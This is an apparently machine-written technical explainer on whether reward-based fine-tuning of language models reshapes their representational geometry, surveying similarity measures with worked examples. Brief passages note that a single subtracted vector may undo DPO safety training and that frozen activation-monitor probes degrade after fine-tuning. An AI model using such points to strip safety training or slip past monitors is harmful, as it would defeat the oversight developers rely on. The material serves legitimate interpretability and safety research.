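# Does reinforcement fine-tuning reorganize a network's representational geometry around the reward signal?

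## What would it mean for a network's geometry to be organized around reward?

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant, so developers tune it further, adjusting its weights using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or a program that checks its answers. This can change the model's behaviour a great deal. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

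Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* that when training makes an unwanted behaviour rarer, it may have removed the mechanism behind the behaviour, built a competing mechanism, rotated the representation that supports the behaviour, moved the model away from the states that trigger it, or weakened the path from those states to the output. Researchers can't distinguish these changes by reading only the model's answers. They therefore compare its internal activations before and after tuning to see whether their arrangement changed and whether the new arrangement follows the reward.

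### Hidden states and the distances between them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, also called transformer blocks, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or representation. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and the model uses these scores to pick one.

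A vector is also a point in space, so any two inputs have a distance between their representations. Representational geometry is the pattern of distances and angles among the representations of a set of inputs. It stays the same if all the points rotate together, even though their coordinates change.

A network's geometry is organized around reward, or reward-aligned, when distances between its representations track differences in reward beyond what other properties of the inputs explain. For example, a model might be given a good and a bad answer about baking bread, and a good and a bad answer about filing a tax return. A pretrained model plausibly groups these mostly by subject, so the two bread answers lie close together whatever their quality. In a reward-aligned geometry, the good bread answer would lie nearer to the good tax answer than to the bad bread answer. Other properties have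 to be accounted for because, if the good answers also happen to be the long ones, a model that groups answers by length will appear to group them by reward.

### Where the reward enters

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers without using a reward. Ouyang and colleagues began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts.

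Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two steps. In their version, labelers first ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, on those rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how likely a labeler is to prefer one answer to the other. In the second step, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

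Developers often build the reward model by putting one linear layer on top of the SFT model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. The score is then a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so the reward model contains a reward direction by construction. The language model being trained is a separate network. Its reward depends on the answers it writes, and the objective has no term for its hidden states.

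RLHF also includes a brake. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) lowers the reward when the tuned model gives its answers much higher probability than a frozen reference model does, usually the SFT model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

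where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ the model under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible solution has a simple form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

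So the ideal tuned model is the reference model with its answer probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one earns a reward higher by 1. After tuning, the higher-reward answer is about seven times as likely as the other if $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely if $\beta = 0.1$. The formula constrains the answer probabilities but doesn't specify which hidden states produce them.

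Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula and turns it round, writing the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. An awkward normalizing term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to that prompt. What remains is a loss that needs only pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

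with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. DPO has no explicit reward model, and the language model writes no answers during training; it learns from a fixed set of pairs. Strictly speaking this is not reinforcement learning, though it pursues the same objective. It also complicates the question of whether geometry follows "the reward", because a researcher must first choose a stand-in: the preference labels, the implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, or the scores of some outside reward model.

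Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic checker. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, an answer earns a fixed reward if a program verifies it as correct and 0 otherwise. That project trained with PPO, but the usual algorithm is now GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training pushes the probabilities of their tokens up or down in proportion. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the reward from that question has no effect on the update. Most RLVR systems kept a standard KL penalty, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), but some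 omit it. Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) drop both the penalty and the reference model, so a result about "RLVR" may concern a model trained with no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose each of the four answers above has just two coordinates, one for topic and one for quality. In the base model (the model before the tuning under study), the topics are 4 units apart and the quality levels are 1 unit apart. Tuning could then do any of the following.

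| After tuning | Good and bad answer, same topic | Two good answers, different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry preserved, only its use changes | 1 | 4 |
| Every representation shifts by the same vector | 1 | 4 |
| Reward direction amplified threefold | 3 | 4 |
| Arrangement rebuilt around reward | 4 | 1 |

In the preserved case, the later layers or the final matrix respond more strongly to a distinction that was already there. Wang and colleagues formalize a version of this idea by treating the probability of a behaviour as depending on where a hidden state falls within a small subspace, which they call a chart. They call training "rewriting" if it moves the chart, and "reweighting" if it keeps the chart but changes where states fall in it or how strongly the output depends on them. Their reweighting is broader than the table's top row, since states can move far within a fixed chart and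 change their distances from one another.

A constant shift is stranger. If tuning adds the same vector $v$ to every hidden state, then $v$ cancels whenever one subtracts one state from another, and every distance survives exactly. Behaviour may change completely while a table of distances shows nothing. (Angles measured from the origin do change, so the choice of measure matters.)

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO does roughly this. They measured how DPO shifted the final-layer hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-family model on each prompt, then averaged the shifts. The individual shifts were nearly parallel to the average, with cosines mostly in the high 0.9s. Subtracting the average shift from the tuned model's hidden states nearly restored the base model's behaviour.

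Their theoretical argument is less convincing than the measurement. It relies on the fact that DPO's gradient at the final hidden state points along the difference between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. But those tokens vary from example to example, and *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that this fact alone does not imply a common direction across examples. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) also provides contrary evidence. A single fixed vector computed from 1,000 preference pairs cut the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, but the paper concludes that one vector lacks the capacity for preferences that depend on context.

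For reinforcement learning, the case for constant shifts comes mostly from steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors with a reinforcement-learning objective and recovered a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports recovering the full gain on standard mathematics benchmarks. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), vectors trained this way on an image generator produced larger gains than full fine-tuning. These results suggest that a constant shift can be enough, but they don't show that ordinary training produces one. Even a constant vector added at an early layer passes through later layers, which may turn it into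 a different displacement for every input.

Amplification moves good and bad answers apart, whereas a constant shift moves them all by the same amount. For a unit vector $u$ along the reward direction, amplification changes the state $h$ to $h + (k-1)(h\cdot u)\,u$, which stretches the space by a factor of $k$ along $u$ and leaves orthogonal directions unchanged. Each answer's nearest neighbour is still the other answer on its topic at $k = 3$, but would be the answer of equal quality at $k = 5$, so the distinction between amplification and rebuilding becomes less clear as $k$ grows.

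The most dramatic possibility is that fine-tuning rebuilds the geometry around reward, and it can do something like this around other variables. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on reversal-learning tasks, in which the rule linking stimuli to outcomes occasionally flips and the model has to infer which rule applies. After training, the hidden states separated the two contexts more consistently across stimuli. The training objective was plain next-token prediction, so the result shows that such reorganization is possible but not whether reward causes it.

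### Amount, direction and origin

Fine-tuning can change a network's geometry a great deal without organizing it around reward. For example, tuning that moved long answers far from short ones would change most of the distances between the model's representations without making those distances match differences in reward any better.

Wang and colleagues compared DPO and SFT on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much the subspaces associated with repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) overlapped with those of the base model, where 1 means identical. The mean overlap was 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT. SFT therefore changed the geometry more, even though it uses no reward or preference signal.

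Finer measures have the same problem. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that RLVR kept the overall arrangement of representations but changed which ones were nearest neighbours. To tell whether that change organized the representations around reward, one would have to check whether the new neighbours earned more similar rewards than the old ones.

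Even if a network's geometry tracks reward, reinforcement fine-tuning may not have caused it. The base model was trained on many good and bad answers and may already separate them in its representations, in which case fine-tuning started with that structure and perhaps strengthened it. The minimum control is to take the same measurement on the base model. The right baseline also depends on the training stage being studied, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may have created structure that was already present when RLHF began.

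Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, designed a method with this distinction in mind. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a learned dictionary. They trained one dictionary on activations pooled from the base model and its later checkpoints, so each feature was the same direction in every checkpoint. A feature created during training would be inactive in the base model and active later, while an inherited feature would be active from the start.

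Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics substantially changed only about ten features. The features that grew were mostly markers of arithmetic operators, step breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding their directions to the base model raised its strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.192, compared with 0.175 for the fully trained model. Strict accuracy requires both the right answer and the answer wrapper used in training. Accuracy with formatting ignored changed only modestly.

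That looks like inheritance, but the phrase "reward direction" can mislead. If the checker requires answers to be in a wrapper, a direction that tracks reward may track formatting. Du and colleagues also measured drift as the change in a feature's average activation, and that average rises whether the feature is amplified or shifted by a constant.

### What depends on the answer

Auditors often rely on probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property such as "this request is harmful" from a hidden state $h$. A developer may train a probe once and keep using it as the model changes. A linear probe computes $w\cdot h + b$, so shifting every hidden state by a constant $v$ adds $w\cdot v$ to every score, and resetting the threshold corrects for this. Rotating the hidden states preserves every distance between them but can still make the probe inaccurate.

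*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that frozen probes lost accuracy after fine-tuning, while probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss. Fine-tuning had preserved the information but changed the direction that encoded it. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), supervised training to teach refusals, on as few as 256 examples, lowered standard probes' scores by 8.1 points on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. That was imitation training, so it is uncertain how far the figure applies to reward-based tuning.

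Geometry can also help an auditor find out what a model learned from tuning. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* compares the open model OLMo 2 7B just before and just after DPO. It takes the difference in activations on prompts where the two versions respond differently, and uses it to look for the training data behind the new behaviour. The approach is easiest to interpret if the change lies along a few directions.

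Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models how to behave and not what to believe. Their work raises a serious practical concern, because if subtracting one vector undoes safety training, anyone who holds the weights can undo it. But the claim about belief goes well beyond the evidence. The displacements come from the final layer, right next to the output, where a general preference for certain tokens could show up as a common direction whatever had happened in the layers below. A rebuilt geometry would not prove the opposite either, since training could rebuild it around length or flattery if the raters had in fact rewarded those.

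## How are representations compared before and after tuning?

To measure how tuning changed a model's geometry, researchers run the same texts through the model before and after tuning, record the hidden states, and score how much their arrangement differs. This score doesn't take the rewards into account, so researchers need a second test to find out whether the geometry moved towards the reward.

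### Recording the hidden states

The model must process exactly the same tokens before and after tuning, so researchers fix the texts in advance. If each version generated its own answers, differences in the representations could come from the texts as well as the weights. The choice of texts limits which changes the comparison can detect. Chan and colleagues wanted to know whether RLVR preserves geometry during reasoning, so they used step-by-step reasoning at the hardest level of their dataset. A comparison using encyclopedia sentences might have missed a change that affects only mathematics.

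A text has one hidden state per token at each layer, so researchers must choose which to use. In these models a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect a whole answer. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses the last token of the input. It studies how geometry changes when the prompt changes and the weights stay fixed, but most of its method carries over to tuning. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), which compares fine-tuned translation models, instead averages the hidden states over the tokens of the translation.

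The choice between averaging over tokens and using only the last one can decide the result. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models' representations of captions with vision models' representations of the matching images. They found a clear similarity when they averaged over tokens, but no strong signal when they used the last token of the bare caption. Chan and colleagues avoided the choice by keeping every token as a separate point. This loses no information, but longer answers then contribute more points. A reward is assigned to a whole answer, so a test of reward alignment needs one vector per answer.

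For each layer, the recording yields a matrix $X$ for the base model and a matrix $Y$ for the tuned one, with a row for each of the $n$ inputs and a column for each of the $d$ units (the coordinates of the hidden state). Tuning doesn't change the architecture, so layer 12 of one model can be compared directly with layer 12 of the other. Huh and colleagues compared models of different depths, so they had to score every pair of layers and take the highest score.

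Comparing each layer separately matters because some layers may change much more than others. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte switched prompts, their measure of change ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the early layers and from 0.1 to 1 in the top layers.

Most methods then center the data by subtracting each column's mean, which removes any constant shift. Huh and colleagues also scaled every vector to length 1 and clipped the largest 5% of values, because a few coordinates in a transformer can take extreme values that would dominate every distance. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are already centered.

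### Comparing distances and inner products

Neuroscientists met the comparison problem first, and in a harder form. A brain scanner records activity in small blocks of tissue, and nothing says which block corresponds to which unit of a computer model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing tables of distances instead. For each system, the researcher computes the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs, which gives a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Representational similarity analysis (RSA) then correlates the two tables:

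$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}_{\,i<j}\big(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\big).$$

RSA is a family of methods, because the researcher chooses both the distance and the correlation. Shifts and rotations don't change Euclidean distances. With a rank correlation, the result is also unaffected by uniform scaling and any other change that keeps the distances in the same order. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, which correlated two activity patterns to get each RDM entry and then compared RDMs with a rank correlation. Correlating patterns involves subtracting each pattern's average over units, which depends on the coordinate system, so a rotation or most constant shifts can change this kind of RDM.

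Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from inner products instead of distances. The two tables are closely related. If $K=XX^\top$ holds the inner products, the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$, an identity that *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) uses to move between them. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two models' centered tables, treating each table as one long vector. It simplifies to

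$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores shifts, rotations and uniform scaling. With few inputs and wide hidden states the standard estimate runs high, so Klabunde and colleagues point to a debiased version for that case.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to the comparison of neural networks, but the measure draws on older statistics. Its numerator comes from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a 2005 test of statistical independence, and its linear version equals the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976.

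Kornblith and colleagues also explain why a score should ignore rotations but not every invertible linear map. An earlier tool, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds weighted sums of units that correlate as strongly as possible between two networks, and it ignores all such maps. One argument for ignoring them is that the next layer's weights could undo any invertible map. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that when the hidden states have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, a score of this kind can't distinguish between any two full-rank representations. This would be the case with a thousand answers and a model with 4,096 units per layer. Even with more inputs, CCA can't detect whether reward tuning has stretched the space along a reward direction, because that stretching is an invertible linear map.

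### Rotating one model onto the other

An orthogonal Procrustes comparison rotates one cloud of points, with reflections allowed, until it fits the other as closely as possible, and then measures the remaining gap. Its name comes from the bandit of Greek myth who made his guests fit his bed, though this version may turn the guest but not stretch him. Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966:

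$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*}\,.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. On raw data this distance ignores only rotation. Centering makes it ignore shifts, and dividing by the size of each cloud makes it ignore uniform scaling. The result is a similarity between 0 and 1:

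$$s(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}.$$

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, prove that the angle whose cosine is $s$ is a true distance and so obeys the triangle inequality, unlike the usual RSA and CKA scores. The angle therefore gives bounds on the total change over several stages of training, which one minus CKA does not. If SFT moves the geometry by 10 degrees and reinforcement learning then moves it by 5, the final model must lie between 5 and 15 degrees from the base model.

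Chan and colleagues checked whether the best-fitting rotation was close to a permutation, with each unit in one model corresponding to one unit in the other, or dense, with each unit becoming a mixture of many.

### Comparing neighbours

RSA, CKA and Procrustes use every pair of inputs, and distant pairs usually carry the most weight. Huh and colleagues doubted that this was what they wanted. CKA had shown them only a very weak trend towards agreement between models, and they argued that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. They turned to neighbour overlap. For each input $i$, find the set $N_k(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, and average the share that the two sets have in common:

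$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_i \big|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\big|.$$

The score ignores any change that leaves those sets intact, including changes to exact distances and the large-scale arrangement, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. It also depends heavily on $k$ and $n$. The overlap trivially reaches 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026). With $k=10$, two unrelated models would share about 10% of neighbours by chance on 100 inputs, but about 1% on 1,000.

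Definitions of neighbour overlap also vary. Chan and colleagues divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets, so two models that share 8 out of 10 neighbours score 0.67 on their scale and 0.8 on the one above. Readers have to convert between scales before comparing figures from papers that use different definitions.

Huh and colleagues also introduced a hybrid, centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which applies CKA only to pairs that are neighbours in both models. Write $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the two centered tables of inner products, and let $\alpha_{ij}=1$ if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both tables under comparison, and 0 otherwise. Then

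$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}},\qquad A(K,L)=\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}.$$

When $k$ covers all the inputs, this score equals CKA. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses both scores to compare a base model with versions tuned by reinforcement learning and by SFT. It compares representations because benchmark accuracy can fall due to a formatting mismatch as well as lost ability.

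The two papers normalize CKNNA differently, which affects what a high score means. In Huh and colleagues' formula, $A(K,K)$ covers all the neighbour pairs of the first model, so pairs that are no longer neighbours after tuning still count in the denominator and lower the score. The formula in *RL's Razor* applies the same mask to every term, keeping only pairs that are neighbours in both models. Pairs that tuning separated are therefore left out of the calculation, and a high score shows only that the remaining neighbours kept similar inner products.

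### Comparing subspaces and single units

Hidden states usually vary much more along some directions than others. The few directions with the most variation span a subspace, and principal angles measure how far two subspaces point apart. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) credits the method to Björck and Golub (1973) and applies it to changes in weights. *One Model to Translate Them All?* applies it to hidden states, layer by layer. It takes the top $r$ directions of variation in each model as the columns of $V_X$ and $V_Y$, and finds the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $V_X^\top V_Y$. The angles are

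$$\theta_i=\arccos\sigma_i .$$

An angle near 0 means the two subspaces share a direction, and an angle near 90 degrees means a direction in one is almost absent from the other. The mean of the squared cosines is an overlap score between 0 and 1. Shifts, uniform scaling and any rearrangement within the subspace don't change these angles, but rotating one model's whole space generally does. The angles are therefore meaningful only if the two models share a coordinate system.

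Two networks trained from different random starting points don't. The 57th unit of one has nothing to do with the 57th unit of the other, which is why most of these methods discard rotations. A tuned model is a special case because its training began from the base model's weights, so it inherits the base model's coordinates and a researcher can compare the units one by one. Chan and colleagues do this by correlating each column of $X$ with the same column of $Y$ across all token positions:

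$$\rho_j=\frac{X_{:j}^\top Y_{:j}}{\|X_{:j}\|\,\|Y_{:j}\|}.$$

High CKA together with low values of $\rho_j$ suggests that tuning rotated the hidden states without changing their arrangement much.

Checking only which neurons are active is a weaker comparison. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, models fine-tuned separately on different language pairs used largely the same neurons, but their main directions of variation diverged in the upper layers.

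Shared coordinates also let a researcher separate the change into different kinds, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte did for prompts. They fitted increasingly flexible maps from one set of hidden states to the other: a constant shift, then a rotation with uniform scaling, then separate scaling of each axis after the rotation, then any affine map (a linear map plus a shift), and then a small neural network. They tested each map on inputs not used to fit it, so the extra accuracy at each step estimates how much of the change is of that kind. They also put the mapped states back into the running model to test whether its behaviour changed to match.

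In six language and vision-language models, shifts and rotations explained much of the change and improved agreement with the behaviour under the new prompt, but the affine map was the first to nearly recover the geometry of the new task. If the distances are Euclidean, this is partly a mathematical necessity, because shifts, rotations and uniform scaling keep all distances in the same order and so can't bring that order any closer to the one a task predicts.

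### Testing for alignment with reward

All the scores so far compare the tuned model with the base model. Testing whether the geometry follows reward requires comparing each model with the reward. RSA allows this because an RDM need not come from a network. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes testing a hypothesis by comparing the distances it predicts with the measured ones.

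Cheng and Kriegeskorte showed models photographs and asked either whether there were people in them or how many people there were. For the second question, they built a target RDM from the differences between the counts and measured how well each model's RDM correlated with it under each prompt. The same method gives a first test of reward alignment if we replace the counts with rewards and the two prompts with the weights before and after tuning.

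A plain correlation can mislead, however, when reward overlaps with something else. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) measured such an overlap in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They trained agents to navigate a maze and tested whether the networks grouped locations by the best next move or by symmetry, meaning that the maze's structure made the locations equivalent. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best move, so a network that grouped locations purely by symmetry would also appear to group them by move. The reverse confusion was much less likely, since only 5% of the pairs with a shared best move were symmetric.

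Halvagal and colleagues also compared each group's similarity with the average over all pairs, before and after training. They needed that baseline because early training made the network's representations of nearly all the locations more similar to each other.

Multiple regression handles overlapping explanations by fitting them together. The brain-imaging study *Distributed cognitive maps reflecting real distances between places and views* recorded responses to 32 combinations of place, view and heading. It regressed the distances between those responses on the physical distances, along with differences in image texture and visible landmarks. This tested whether the distances between responses tracked real space or only what the pictures looked like.

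The same design works for a tuned model. For answers $i$ and $j$ with hidden states $h$, rewards $r$ and lengths $\ell$, one fits

$$\|h_i-h_j\|^2=\beta_0+\beta_R(r_i-r_j)^2+\beta_T T_{ij}+\beta_L(\ell_i-\ell_j)^2+\beta_S S_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$T_{ij}$ is 1 if answers $i$ and $j$ are on different topics and 0 otherwise, $S_{ij}$ measures how much they differ in style, such as their use of headings and bullet points, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. The researcher fits the equation once with the base model's hidden states and once with the tuned model's, using the same answers and the same layer. The base model's $\beta_R$ estimates how much reward structure was already there, and the difference between the two values of $\beta_R$ estimates how much tuning added.

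The test works only if the set includes short good answers and long bad ones. If every good answer is long and every bad one short, the reward and length tables are identical and no regression can separate them. Ordinary standard errors don't apply, because each answer appears in many pairs. A simple alternative is to shuffle the rewards among the answers many times and count how often the shuffled rewards give a coefficient as large as the real one. The controls are still needed after subtracting the base model's coefficient, because tuning may have amplified the representation of length itself.

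### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units, and four answers produce the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate represents topic and the second represents quality. Good answers, which get reward 1, have a second coordinate of 1, and bad answers, which get reward 0, have −1. As in the earlier four-answer example, the activations vary much more with topic than with quality.

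If tuning adds the same vector to all four points, centering removes it. CKA and Procrustes similarity stay at exactly 1, and the regression coefficients don't change.

Now suppose that tuning triples the quality axis instead, which moves the answers to (±10, ±3). The distance between a good and a bad answer on the same topic goes from 2 to 6. For these points $X^\top X$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 400 and 4, $Y^\top Y$ has 400 and 36, and $X^\top Y$ has 400 and 12. So

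$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{400^2+12^2}{\sqrt{400^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{400^2+36^2}}\approx 0.997,\qquad s=\frac{400+12}{\sqrt{404}\,\sqrt{436}}\approx 0.982.$$

CKA squares each direction's contribution in its numerator, so the largest direction dominates. Topic contributes 400² = 160,000 and quality 12² = 144. Procrustes similarity adds 400 and 12 without squaring them, so it falls further, to a value corresponding to an angle of about 11 degrees. The other measures do not change.

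| Measure | What it ignores | Result after tripling the quality axis |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | Any change that keeps the distances in order | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Shift, rotation, uniform scaling | 0.997 |
| Procrustes similarity | Shift, rotation, uniform scaling | 0.982 |
| Neighbour overlap (Euclidean, $k=1$) | Any change that keeps each input's neighbour | 1 |
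| CKNNA ($k=1$) | Most changes beyond the nearest neighbours | 1 |
| Principal angle between the top directions | Shift, uniform scaling, changes outside the top direction | 0 degrees |
| Unit-by-unit correlation | Shift, separate scaling of each unit | 1 |

The regression fits the squared distances for all six pairs of the four answers. Before tuning, the squared distance is 4 for a pair that differs only in quality, 400 for one that differs only in topic, and 404 for one that differs in both. A topic coefficient of 400 and a reward coefficient of 4 fit these exactly. After tuning, the squared distances are 36, 400 and 436, so the topic coefficient is still 400 but the reward coefficient is now 36. Tuning made the reward coefficient nine times as large, while CKA fell by only 0.003. A similarity score near 1 therefore doesn't rule out reward-aligned change.

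Cheng and Kriegeskorte's series of maps would also detect the change in this case. In that series, scaling the axes separately accounts for about 99% of the change. In a real network, the reward direction would probably involve many units, and the same stretch would then appear at the affine step.

The example also shows why the regression controls for topic and uses squared distances. Without the topic control, the correlation between squared distance and reward difference is negative both before and after tuning (−0.49 and −0.43), because the closest pairs are same-topic pairs, which happen to differ in reward. With plain distances, the topic coefficient falls from 18.1 to 14.9 even though the topic axis never moved. Squared distances avoid this because they add up across perpendicular directions.

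Neighbour overlap can also mislead. Chan and colleagues choose neighbours by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the origin. In the original arrangement, each answer's nearest neighbour by cosine is the other answer on its topic. Adding (100, 0) to all four points without centering them makes the nearest neighbour the answer of equal quality on the other topic. The overlap drops from 1 to 0, and the new neighbours match in reward, even though the distances between the answers have not changed.

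A careful study would also report $\beta_R$ both on its own and relative to the other coefficients, because its size alone can mislead. Tripling both axes would multiply every coefficient by nine without favouring reward. Conversely, if tuning shrank the topic axis from ±10 to ±1 and left quality unchanged, CKA would fall to 0.71 and $\beta_R$ would stay at 4, but $\beta_R$ would go from a hundredth of the topic coefficient to being equal to it.

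To test whether the model represents reward in the same way across topics, we can check whether a good answer on one topic is closer to good answers on another topic than to bad ones. Suppose quality moved baking answers along one axis and tax answers along a perpendicular axis. The model would separate good from bad within each topic, but a good baking answer would be equally far from good and bad tax answers, with both squared distances at 402. If the topics shared a quality axis, the squared distances to the good and bad tax answers would be 400 and 404 before tuning, and 400 and 436 after the axis triples.

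## Why might reward training reshape geometry, or leave it alone?

Reward training might reshape a network's geometry because the network could predict reward more easily if it placed situations with similar rewards and similar futures close together. But training might also leave the geometry mostly alone, because a pretrained language model already has useful representations and may be able to earn more reward by changing little more than how it uses them.

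### A distance built from reward

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. An agent in state $s$ picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r_s^a$, and moves to a new state with probabilities $P_s^a$. Each step of delay discounts a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible.

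Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. An agent could treat them as one state without losing any reward. But the definition is all or nothing, so a tiny difference in one probability makes two states count as different. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2004, replaced it with a distance that grows smoothly as states become less alike. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives its simplest form:

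$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big(|r_s^a-r_{s'}^a|+\gamma\,W_d(P_s^a,P_{s'}^a)\Big).$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, $W_d$ is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over states into the other, where the distance from state $u$ to state $v$ is $d(u,v)$. The definition is circular, since the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that follow them. One can solve it by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the remaining error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the distances converge to a single solution.

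Suppose state A leads to a goal with probability 0.8 and state B leads to it with probability 0.6. Otherwise, both lead to a dead end. The goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, the dead end gives no reward, and $\gamma=0.9$. The goal and the dead end are 1 apart, and turning A's probabilities into B's means moving 0.2 of probability from the goal to the dead end. So A and B are $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ apart. Their values, 0.72 and 0.54, also differ by 0.18.

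In general the distance is an upper bound on the difference in value:

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(s')|\le d(s,s').$$

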